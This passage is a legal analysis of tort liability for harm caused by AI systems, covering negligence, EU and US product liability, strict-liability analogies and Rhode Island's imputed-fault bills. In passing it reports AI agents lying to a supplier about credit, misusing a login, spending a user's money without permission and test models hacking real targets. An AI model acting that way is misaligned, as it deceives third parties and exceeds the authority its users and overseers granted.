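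The Taskforce applies both examples to AI. If a National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust buys a diagnostic tool and a defect in it harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it undertook to provide. An employer must provide a safe system of work whether people or software run it. If the wholesaler let an AI system direct its forklift trucks and one hit a packer, the packer could rely on that duty.

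In present English law, a claimant can get closest to vicarious liability for an AI system by claiming that a hospital trust breached its own duty. According to A&O Shearman, a trust could be liable for a fault in an AI tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would be liable for its own breach, so a court wouldn't have to find that the tool committed a tort.

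The summaries of the Taskforce's statement leave it uncertain whether the party with the duty is liable when no one was negligent. Mishcon de Reya writes that this party is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin take the test from *Woodland*, under which the party who did the delegated work must have been negligent. If the developer was careless, the hospital is liable under both summaries. If the hospital and the developer were both careful and the tool still missed a tumour, no person was negligent in doing the work, so the *Woodland* test is not met.

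A non-delegable duty does not guarantee a cure, so a patient whose tumour no careful radiologist could have seen should lose, whoever or whatever read the scan. The case is harder when a carefully built tool missed a tumour that a careful radiologist would have seen. The patient can argue that the hospital owed a diagnosis of a certain standard and did not provide it. The hospital can reply that liability under *Woodland* requires a negligent person, and there was none. The patient's argument seems fairer, since the hospital would have had to pay if its radiologist had made the same mistake. But accepting it would require a court to judge the tool's work by a human standard, which the court in *Woodland* did not do.

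An older case about tools favours the hospital. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a metal tool splintered and a fragment damaged a worker's eye. The manufacturer had been careless, but the House of Lords held that the employer was not liable because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have discovered the defect. Parliament reversed this result for employees in 1969. Under the 1969 Act, a defect in work equipment counts as the employer's negligence if any third party was at fault for it, even one who can't be identified. Patients have no equivalent statute, and the Act still requires that someone was at fault. A court would have to decide whether a diagnostic system is more like a tool or an outside contractor who does part of the hospital's job. The Taskforce's example assumes it is like a contractor, which seems the better comparison for a system that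 reads scans itself.

A hospital that pays may recover the money from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 only if the developer is also liable for the same damage. If the developer took reasonable care and is not liable on any other basis, the hospital bears the loss unless its contract provides otherwise.

### Harm that reasonable care leaves

Outside these special relationships, a company that took reasonable care does not have to pay. Lavy acknowledged to the Law Gazette that respondents to the Taskforce's consultation had asked about this gap. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* also questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders.

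A formula from a US case shows why the gap exists. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required when its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose one in 1,000 credit statements that an agent sends is seriously wrong, and each bad statement costs a supplier $200,000. The expected loss is $200 per statement. If an employee can check a statement for $10, a company that skips the check is careless. Now suppose the check leaves one bad statement in 100,000. The remaining expected loss is $2 per statement, so a second $10 check would cost more than it saves and the law does not require it. The supplier that receives the one remaining bad statement loses $200,000 and has no claim in negligence. English judges weigh the same considerations, usually without using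 a formula.

AI agents could make such losses more common by doing far more work than the employees they replace. They may also make mistakes that would be careless if a person made them, even though the people who built and supervised them were careful.

### The supplier's negligence claims

The wholesaler in the supplier's case did not take reasonable care, so this gap does not protect it. It let an agent send statements about the wholesaler's credit without review, gave the agent a deadline and apparently set no limits on its methods. A false statement to a supplier is an obvious risk of this arrangement, and a review by the finance manager would probably have prevented this one.

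Duty remains the main obstacle, because the supplier lost only money. In England, the supplier can probably overcome it for the credit statement. In *Esso Petroleum v Mardon* (1976), an oil company had told a prospective tenant that a petrol station would sell far more petrol than it did, and the Court of Appeal held that a party negotiating a contract can owe a duty to take care over such statements. Some US states allow claims for careless statements mainly against defendants whose business is supplying information, and a wholesaler is not in that business. Negligence is harder to establish for the misused login and the cancelled orders in either country, because there is generally no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. The rival buyers have the same problem, and they received no statement on which to base a claim.

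The wholesaler will also ask why the supplier shipped $200,000 of stock without independently checking its customer's credit. If the supplier was careless, a court can reduce the damages, though the Taskforce stresses that in English law this defence never defeats a claim entirely.

The claim against the developer is much weaker. The Taskforce thinks a company that builds a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it. Purchasing is a foreseeable use, so that point alone would not protect the developer, but the developer also had no dealings with the supplier and caused no physical harm. A firm that had built and sold a specialized purchasing agent would be easier to sue, especially if it knew that the agent made errors a supplier could not detect. The Taskforce also considers it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for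 creating a source of danger that someone else misuses. It expects such cases to be rare, and nobody misused the model here.

The supplier's lawyer should still ask for the developer's test results. If they show that the model tends to lie when stock runs short, and the developer never warned its customers, the wholesaler may have a claim under its licence, unless the licence excludes one. If the wholesaler becomes insolvent, any money it recovers will normally be shared among all its creditors, so the supplier will receive only a part.

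## Using liability that needs no wrongdoer

The makers of the household robot in the Law Commission's example tested it thoroughly, so the infant it injured may have no claim in negligence. Under strict liability, the makers' care would not be a defence. Each strict liability rule applies in its own circumstances, such as when a product is defective or when a car crashes while driving itself.

Judges and legislatures made most of these rules for physical dangers such as explosives, animals and vehicles, so they help the infant more than they help a supplier that has lost $200,000.

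| Rule | Trigger | Who pays | Losses it covers | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | A defect in a product, including software | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or distributor | Injury, damage to property not used only for work, loss of private data | Nobody could have discovered the defect; the victim was at fault |
| US product liability | A defect in a product, which may include software | The manufacturer or seller | Injury and damage to other property | In many states, the victim or someone else was at fault |
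| Abnormally dangerous activities (US) | Harm from a danger that care cannot remove | Whoever carries on the activity | Injury and property damage | The victim accepted the danger |
| Animals (England) | Harm by a dangerous species, or by an animal with a known dangerous trait | The keeper | Injury and property damage | The victim was at fault or accepted the danger |
| Things in one's custody (France) | A thing plays an active part in causing harm | Whoever uses, directs and controls it | Most kinds of loss | An outside event that nobody could foresee or resist |
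| Self-driving cars (Great Britain) | An accident while the car drives itself | The car's insurer | Injury and property damage | The victim was at fault |

### Defective products in the EU

EU law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products since the 1980s, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles this by listing software among products. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

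A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning. They normally judge the product as it was when it went on sale. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, for example because it can send out updates, they judge the product as it was when that control ended. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore can't argue that the model was safe at launch and that a later update made it defective.

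The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court will often presume the defect or the link. The infant's lawyer would start by asking for the robot's logs and test results. Once the claim looks plausible, the makers must disclose the relevant evidence they hold, and if they don't, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury, which seems to describe a cleaning robot that hurts a child while cleaning. If such a defect typically causes that kind of injury, the court presumes causation too.

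Another presumption helps where the malfunction is less obvious. A claimant who faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or causation, particularly because the technology is complex, need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The makers can rebut any of these presumptions, but this will be hard if nobody knows why the injury happened.

The makers' best remaining defence is that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is harder to prove than reasonable care because it depends on what anyone could have found, not on how hard the makers looked. Member states may drop the defence, and Finland excludes it, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026). The makers also cannot exclude their liability by contract, or reduce it because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the injury.

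The developer of a defective model inside the robot would be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product counts as a manufacturer. This matters for AI agents because many companies use another company's model in the agents they sell under their own brand. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that such a company will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses.

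The EU rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of private data. They cover financial loss only if it follows from one of these, such as the wages an injured person can't earn. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a review of policies on harm by AI agents, includes an example of each kind of case. In 2021 Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a child plug a phone charger halfway into a socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. A burn from doing so would be the kind of harm the rules cover. In 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, which the rules do not cover because the loss was purely financial.

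They also exempt a manufacturer that never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI could probably have relied on this exemption after the Hugging Face intrusion, since its agents were taking an internal test. Hugging Face could not have claimed in any case, because only natural persons have a right to compensation.

### Which states have adopted the rules

Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will miss the deadline. In September, Lanphear and colleagues counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. They found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

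Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). A committee of Sweden's parliament backed a bill in November, but its proposed start date is 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

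A claimant can lose a case because a state implemented a directive late. In *Faccini Dori v Recreb* (1994), a woman who had signed up at Milan's railway station for an English course tried to cancel it under a directive that Italy had not yet implemented. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could not rely on the directive against a private company. An Austrian injured by defective software in January may face the same result. However, national courts must interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as they can, and a state that implements one late may have to pay compensation.

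The national laws will also differ, although the directive mostly forbids that. Finland and Sweden have left "excessive" out of the rule on difficulties of proof, which may make the presumption easier to get. Lanphear and colleagues expect claimants to choose their courts accordingly.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. Companies could have brought claims under it too, including for financial losses where national law compensates them, so it would have been more useful to a business like the supplier than the product rules are, even though it would not have created strict liability.

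The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, was enough. The Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover the testing and development of AI. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, also connects the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, including harm before commercial release. The product rules leave a gap here, because the most capable models may do harm before anyone sells them.

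### Products and services in the United States

Most US states make sellers strictly liable for defective products, but Haykel notes that courts have usually treated standalone software as a service. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption. It also includes other things if they are distributed and used in a way similar enough to tangible property.

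Courts have been especially reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that an algorithm New Jersey courts used to help decide whom to release before trial was not a product either.

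The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about a chatbot app. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions within it. She also let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component.

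The distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply when the alleged defect is that the model encourages despair, because the only sign of that defect is what the chatbot writes. An AI agent that uses logins and places orders should be easier to treat as a product than a chatbot, since a court can look at what it does instead of what it says. The purchasing agent's false credit statement is hard to classify because it is both something the agent says and something it does.

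*Garcia* settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and none appears to have decided since whether a chatbot is a product. Other trial judges have disagreed about comparable software. In 2023, a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them continue. In similar suits, a federal judge in the same state considered the platforms' features one at a time and held that some, such as parental controls, could be products.

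Congress could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. It does not appear to have passed by early December 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a broader push by senators of both parties to impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced models. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill, the RISE Act, would instead protect developers from some claims over professional uses if they disclose enough about their models.

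### How a design defect brings fault back in

Even if a court accepts that an AI system is a product, the claimant still has to prove that it was defective. Manufacturing defects are easy to prove. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack, it differs from the manufacturer's own design, and the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. AI systems rarely fail like this, because every copy of a model is identical, so a claimant usually has to argue that the design itself was defective.

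Under the Restatement (Third), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Suppose a filter would stop 90% of a chatbot's dangerous medical answers but would also block 20% of its harmless ones. To decide whether the developer should have used it, a court has to weigh the injuries the filter would prevent against the usefulness the chatbot would lose. This is nearly the same calculation as Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Lior reports that some scholars think neither negligence nor design-defect claims can work for AI, because fault becomes unclear when a system makes its own harmful decisions, but Lior thinks the existing doctrines are flexible enough.

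Comparing designs is easier than finding out what an engineer was thinking. The best evidence may come from the developer's other models. In Anthropic's hacking tests, one unreleased model stopped when it concluded its target was real, while another carried on. If a company sold the model that carried on, a claimant could cite the one that stopped as a safer alternative, provided it was about as useful and was available at the time.

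Some states do more to keep the rule strict. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's highest court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The claimant can also win by proving that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

European courts apply an expectations test, but they can't entirely avoid the comparison either. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), English patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when nobody could screen blood for it. The judge held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the infection. In more recent cases on artificial hips, English judges have let manufacturers point to the trade-offs in their designs. The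 same disagreement will arise over a diagnostic system that misses one tumour in twenty. No patient is entitled to expect perfection, so a court has to choose a standard. The obvious candidates are a competent radiologist and the best rival system.

The robot case is easier because a child at home is entitled to expect that the robot won't hit them. Product liability is therefore closest to strict liability when a physical accident should plainly never happen, and it resembles negligence when everyone expects a system to make some mistakes.

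A defendant may also share the loss with others. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. Haykel calls this the first such verdict against a maker of automated vehicles. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road, so Tesla owed a third of the compensatory damages. Under the new EU rules, the driver's fault would not have reduced the victims' claims against the manufacturer.

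### Abnormally dangerous activities

US courts also impose strict liability for activities such as blasting, whether or not the explosives were defective. The Restatement (Third) requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. The activity must also be uncommon, so driving does not qualify.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Developers do not know how to make these systems reliably safe, and many experts think they could cause a catastrophe. A serious risk therefore remains even when developers take reasonable care, and a developer liable only for carelessness can ignore that risk. The requirement that the activity be uncommon is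 not a major obstacle for training, because only a few companies train the most advanced models, but it is a bigger obstacle for deployment, because ordinary businesses now use AI systems every day.

Huberman argued the opposite in 2021, reasoning that machines such as self-driving cars may well be safer than the people they replace, and that it would be odd to call an activity abnormally dangerous if it makes accidents less common. Wild animals and explosives create risks beyond those people normally impose on each other, whereas a safer self-driving car reduces an existing risk.

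The two arguments concern different activities. Huberman writes about physical machines that take over familiar tasks, so their record can be compared with that of humans doing the same work. Weil is concerned with systems whose abilities nobody fully understands, and a model that can break into hundreds of companies at once does not replace any particular employee whose record could serve as a comparison. Huberman's comparison also has to account for volume. If a purchasing agent makes half as many errors per message as a clerk but sends ten times as many messages, it makes five times as many errors in total.

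A court would therefore have to define the activity narrowly. "Using AI" is too broad a category to count as abnormally dangerous, just as "using chemicals" is. Testing a model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards is a better candidate, and the intrusions of 2026 give Weil's argument more support than it had when he published it. But a defendant could cite *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a toxic chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago. Judge Posner refused to impose strict liability because carelessness had probably caused the leak, and negligence law could deal with that. OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise have prevented their intrusions by properly cutting off internet access. Weil's argument is strongest for dangers that would remain even with such precautions.

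The rule also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting more than two miles from a mink farm frightened the mother mink, which killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court held that strict liability did not apply, because people consider blasting dangerous because of flying debris and shock waves, not because it might frighten mink. Similarly, if a court held that advanced AI was abnormally dangerous because it might help cause a catastrophe, someone harmed by a chatbot's bad financial advice could not rely on that ruling.

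English law is even less helpful to claimants. The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) makes a landowner strictly liable when something dangerous escapes from the land, as water did from Mr Rylands's reservoir into a neighbour's mine. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector, who lost because nothing had escaped. Later decisions confined the rule to damage to land and interests in it, so extending it to AI development would require a statute.

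### Animals and things in one's custody

The rules on animals look promising because an animal acts by itself and nobody thinks it has legal duties. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the damage it does. For other animals, the keeper is liable if the damage was likely, or likely to be severe, and came from a trait the keeper knew about. That trait must be unusual or appear only in particular circumstances.

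In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), three horses panicked for an unknown reason, broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one hit a car and badly injured the driver. The keepers had not been careless, but the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two because horses are known to behave this way when terrified. An AI deployer's position is similar in some ways, since it may not be able to predict what its agent will do on a given day but can know that such agents sometimes pursue a goal by improper means.

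The comparison with animals is less convincing on the question of who should pay. A horse's keeper is best placed to control it, and nobody designed the horse. An AI agent has a developer who shaped its behaviour and may change it overnight with an update, which may remove known traits and add new ones. Knowledge of traits also spreads differently. One dog's bite is little evidence about the neighbours' dogs, but if one copy of a model lies to a supplier, every company running that model has reason to worry about its own copy. A rule based on known traits could therefore become strict very quickly for a popular model, at least once the incident was public.

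French law goes further than English law. Under article 1242 of the Civil Code, a person is liable for harm done by things in their custody. In *Jand'heur* (1930), a case about a lorry that had run over a girl, France's highest civil court held that the custodian could not escape liability by proving that they were not at fault, and that the thing did not need to be defective. The custodian has to show an outside cause, such as an event that nobody could foresee or resist. A flaw within an AI system would not be an outside cause, so a deployer could not avoid liability by showing that the system had drifted from its instructions.

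Custody means use, direction and control. In *Franck* (1941), a thief took a car and killed someone with it, and the court held that the owner was no longer its custodian. The same reasoning might help a company if an outsider hijacks its AI agent with hidden instructions, though the company, unlike the owner of the stolen car, would still be using the agent.

The French courts have also sometimes separated custody of a thing's structure from custody of its behaviour. After cylinders of liquid oxygen exploded during delivery, the court held in 1956 that the lower court should have considered whether the carrier had any control over their contents. This distinction would often be hard to apply to an AI agent. The developer controls the model's structure and the deployer controls its use, but the agent's behaviour comes from its training and its instructions together, and a court will often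 be unable to say which of them caused a particular lie. It's also uncertain whether software counts as a "thing" when all it did was send a message.

### Why an insurer pays for self-driving cars

Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer must pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* (2024), a chapter in a handbook on private law and AI, explains the Act as a response to the problem that a car driving itself has no human driver whose fault could make anyone liable. The victim need not prove that the car was defective or drove badly. The person in the driving seat can claim too, unless the accident happened only because they carelessly let the car drive itself when that was not appropriate.

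The insurer covers death, injury and most property damage. It can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame, and can refuse or limit cover for an insured person who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. After paying, it can recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. The insurer and the manufacturer may therefore still argue about defects and carelessness, but by then the victim has been paid.

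Some questions about fault may return when a court decides what "caused" an accident. If a pedestrian runs out in front of a self-driving car that could not have stopped, the insurer will say that the pedestrian caused the accident. The Act does not define causation, so a court might ask whether the car reacted as well as a good driver would have.

Cars suited this scheme because most of what it needed already existed. British drivers have had to insure against injuring others since 1930, and the authorities can trace a car through its number plate. The government decides which vehicles count as self-driving, so courts don't have to. A car accident is a distinct physical event, and insurers have long experience of pricing the consequences. Lior argues that insurance can compensate people harmed by AI without anyone having to settle who was to blame, and that insurers can encourage caution,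 though insurance can also make policyholders less careful.

The chapter on automated vehicles criticises Parliament for not adequately considering other approaches. The Act serves accident victims well, so the criticism matters less to them than to anyone who wants to copy the Act. Doing so for purchasing agents would be hard because no one keeps a register of them, their deployers don't have to be insured, and an insurer would struggle to price every financial loss that an agent's messages might cause.

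### The supplier and purely financial loss

The supplier is unlikely to recover its $200,000 under any of these rules. It cannot use the EU product rules, because it is a company and has suffered none of the listed kinds of damage. The wholesaler also might not count as a manufacturer, unless it developed the agent for its own use or put its own name on it.

A US business can bring a product liability claim, but the economic loss rule generally bars compensation for money lost without injury or damage to other property. A court would treat the supplier's loss as a bad debt, even if the supplier argued that the stock it shipped was lost property. The stock arrived undamaged, and the supplier handed it over willingly, even if it did so because of a lie.

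The dangerous-activity rule also requires physical harm, so it fails too. Even under Weil's approach, the supplier would have to show that its loss came from whatever makes advanced AI abnormally dangerous, but businesses have faced false credit statements for centuries. French law might help the supplier more, because it has no general bar on compensating purely financial loss, but the supplier would have to persuade a court that harm caused by an email counts as harm done by a thing.

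If the wholesaler's AI system had been driving a forklift in an EU warehouse and hit the supplier's delivery driver, the driver could have sued the forklift's manufacturer, and perhaps the developer, without proving that anyone was careless. The injury would itself be strong evidence that something had gone wrong.

Financial loss is different, because businesses routinely and legitimately impose it on each other. A purchasing agent that switches to a cheaper supplier reduces the old supplier's revenue, and an agent that outbids a rival deprives it of stock. If deployers had to pay for every financial loss their agents caused, they would owe their competitors compensation for ordinary competition. A rule that helped the supplier would have to distinguish losses caused by lies from losses caused by better offers, which means judging what the agent did.

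## Drafting a rule that imputes fault to an AI system's conduct

If a court judged an AI purchasing agent as it would judge a human clerk, it could distinguish an agent that gets stock by lying from one that gets it by making a better offer. No US or English court has clear authority to judge an AI system this way, but a legislature could grant it by enacting a rule of imputed fault, which would make a company liable for its AI system's conduct when a human who did the same thing would have been at fault.

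Rhode Island lawmakers considered such a rule in 2025 and again in 2026. The later version is House Bill 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It would make the developer liable however careful it had been, but only if the claimant showed that the AI system's conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it. Vicarious liability has the same structure, except that an employee must have actually committed a tort.

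### Who would pay, and to whom

The earlier version, House Bill 5224, was the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). The two bills share most of their wording, but the 2026 changes altered nearly every limit on the rule:

| | 2025 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Very large models and versions derived from them | Any AI system |
| Who pays | Companies that train such models or heavily fine-tune them | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model |
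| Who can claim | Non-users only | Anyone injured |
| When a user's or intermediary's conduct excuses the developer | They intended the system's conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | They intended it or it resulted from their negligence |
| What the defenses defeat | The new strict liability | All liability, including under existing law |

A model counted as very large in 2025 if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Only a few companies train models on that scale. Without the threshold, the 2026 bill would reach a hospital that fine-tunes a small model on its own records, because fine-tuning means training an existing model further. PRA Group, which buys unpaid consumer debts, raised this problem in its *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (2026). It complained that the bill was not limited to technology companies and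 wanted lawmakers to confine the rule to high-risk applications such as frontier models.

The redrafting also removed the definition of "covered model", but the 2026 bill still uses the term in its definition of fine-tuning and in both defenses. A court would probably read the term to mean any AI system, though a claimant could argue that the defenses now protect nobody.

Weil (2025) explained in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* that the 2025 bill protected only non-users because, unlike users, they had not opted in to the risks of the most advanced systems. The 2026 bill covers users as well, so someone who followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice could sue. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which opposed the bill, still described it as covering harm to non-users.

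Neither version covers defamation, so someone an AI system falsely calls a criminal would have to rely on existing law. A New York State Assembly bill, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (June 2025), copies most of Rhode Island's 2025 text but applies only to companies that originally trained the model.

### When the user is also to blame

If a fraudster tells an AI agent to send fake invoices, the developer is not liable under either Rhode Island bill, because the user intended the conduct. Weil told lawmakers that the 2025 bill would not increase developers' liability for this kind of misuse.

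The 2026 bill deals with careless users better than the 2025 bill, because it excuses the developer only if the user was actually negligent. Suppose a hospital sensibly adopts a diagnostic tool that it knows will sometimes miss a tumour a careful radiologist would have seen. Under the 2025 wording, the developer could argue that the hospital could reasonably have anticipated such a miss, and the hospital could argue that it was not negligent because using the tool was reasonable. The patient might then have no claim against either of them. Because AI systems are widely known to make mistakes, this exception could have excused developers in many of the cases the rule was meant to cover.

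However, a negligent user excuses the developer completely. US courts often divide the loss when two parties contribute to an accident, but a court could not do so under the new section. The claimant would presumably also have to prove that the user was careful, since the developer's liability depends on it. A lawyer suing both companies would have to argue that the deployer was careless and, in case that failed, that it was careful. US courts allow such inconsistent claims. The deployer would gladly supply evidence of its own care, but the developer would be just as eager to prove the deployer negligent.

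### The comparison with a human

The central test is whether the system did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it. Under this test, the developer of the household robot that injured the infant would be liable if a person who swung an arm the same way beside a small child would have been careless. The developer's thorough testing of the robot would not matter.

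The industry group TechNet (2026) objected that no clear human standard of care exists for general-purpose models, because they perform so many functions. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a court would need a standard only for the function the system was performing when it caused the harm. Similarly, a doctor who drives to work has to meet one standard on the road and another in the hospital.

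The objection is stronger where no human does the job in the same way. A self-driving car may have cameras facing in every direction, so a court would have to decide whether to imagine a driver who can see behind the car without turning round. An AI agent might negotiate with 300 suppliers at once and remember every word, which no clerk can do. The bill includes no instructions on how much of the system's eyesight, speed or memory to give the imaginary human.

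A literal comparison with a human could also favour the developer too much. A human guard who shoved an attacking vandal down a flight of stairs might have been acting in lawful self-defence, but a security robot that did the same would have no life to protect. A better comparison would be with someone protecting property, for which the law allows much less force. A drafter could therefore state that an AI system's conduct is never self-defence.

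### Presuming a state of mind

For torts that require a state of mind, such as deceit, the Rhode Island bills use a presumption. A jury would decide whether a person who took similar actions in similar circumstances would probably have had the required knowledge or intention. If so, the jury would have to presume that the AI system had it too, unless the developer persuaded them otherwise. The developer could not argue in its defense that AI systems cannot have mental states.

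TechNet urged lawmakers to remove the presumption, arguing that AI systems have no intent, knowledge or purpose and produce outputs from statistical patterns in their training data. That may be true, but the presumption would still give a jury a way to proceed when a tort requires knowledge and the actor was software. It also keeps some distinction between a lie and a mistake, unlike Ayres and Balkin's proposal to ask whether the people behind a system behaved reasonably. A developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the true figures never reached the agent.

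Courts would need rules about what an AI system counts as knowing. O'Keefe et al. suggest that a system might "know" any information given to it while it was working, and perhaps also information that appeared repeatedly in its training data. The first rule seems workable, but the second could impute far too much knowledge, because a model trained on a large part of the internet has been exposed to an enormous number of facts, along with many false statements about them. O'Keefe et al. also hope that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, will eventually show whether a system foresaw a result.

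The presumption applies only to torts, whereas the main test also covers crimes. A claimant who relied on a computer access crime would therefore have to prove the system's intention without the presumption.

### How the 2026 defenses could remove existing claims

Both versions give the developer two defenses. It can prove that the system met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. Or it can prove a "capabilities failure", in which the system did less than its user wanted or expected but did nothing that would have been wrongful in a human. An example is a translation tool that produces clumsy but accurate French.

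In the 2025 bill, these were defenses only to the new strict liability. They added little, because a claimant already had to prove that the conduct would have been wrongful in a human. In 2026 the drafters made each an "absolute defense" that also covered liability "under the common law or existing statutes". The developer could therefore use them against claims not based on the new rule.

Suppose a company sells an AI system that finds gas leaks too small for any human inspector to notice. The company releases an untested update that stops the system from checking certain pipes, and one of them leaks and explodes. Today the injured could sue the company for carelessly releasing the update, and perhaps for selling a defective product. Under the 2026 bill, the company could defeat both claims by showing that its system had done less than the user expected, and that a human inspector would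 not have been negligent for missing a leak no human could detect. The company's own carelessness would be irrelevant, because the defense depends only on how the system's conduct compares with a human's.

The defense based on the human standard of care causes the same problem. If a developer knew about a fault that slowed a self-driving car's reactions to those of an ordinary careful driver, the developer could escape liability for a death that the car would have avoided without the fault.

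A judge might try to read the defenses more narrowly. US courts are often reluctant to conclude that a statute has abolished common law rights, and the bill's official explanation says only that it would provide people injured by AI with a civil claim. But a judge would find it hard to get round an express reference to the common law. (Claims under federal law would survive, since a state cannot abolish them.)

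The change may have been an accident. In 2025 the sponsors publicly argued for adding a claim, and TechNet complained in its letter that the 2026 defenses were too "narrow", which suggests that it had not noticed how much its members stood to gain. A legislature that copies the bill should keep the 2025 wording, as New York's bill does, or state that the bill does not affect existing claims.

### The case for the bill and its fate

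According to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), the victim of an accident involving AI is unlikely to have a claim against a user who neither intended nor carelessly caused the harm, and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent. Senator Victoria Gu, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would encourage developers to take appropriate precautions.

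Weil's testimony explained why negligence is a weak substitute. Courts tend to ask narrow questions about care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth making or whether the driver should have bought a smaller car. Weil expects them to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer skipped a well-established safety technique, but probably not whether anyone should have released such a system while the known techniques were inadequate. A rule of imputed fault makes the developer consider whether to release the system at all, because it will have to pay for the system's wrongful conduct even if it used every known technique.

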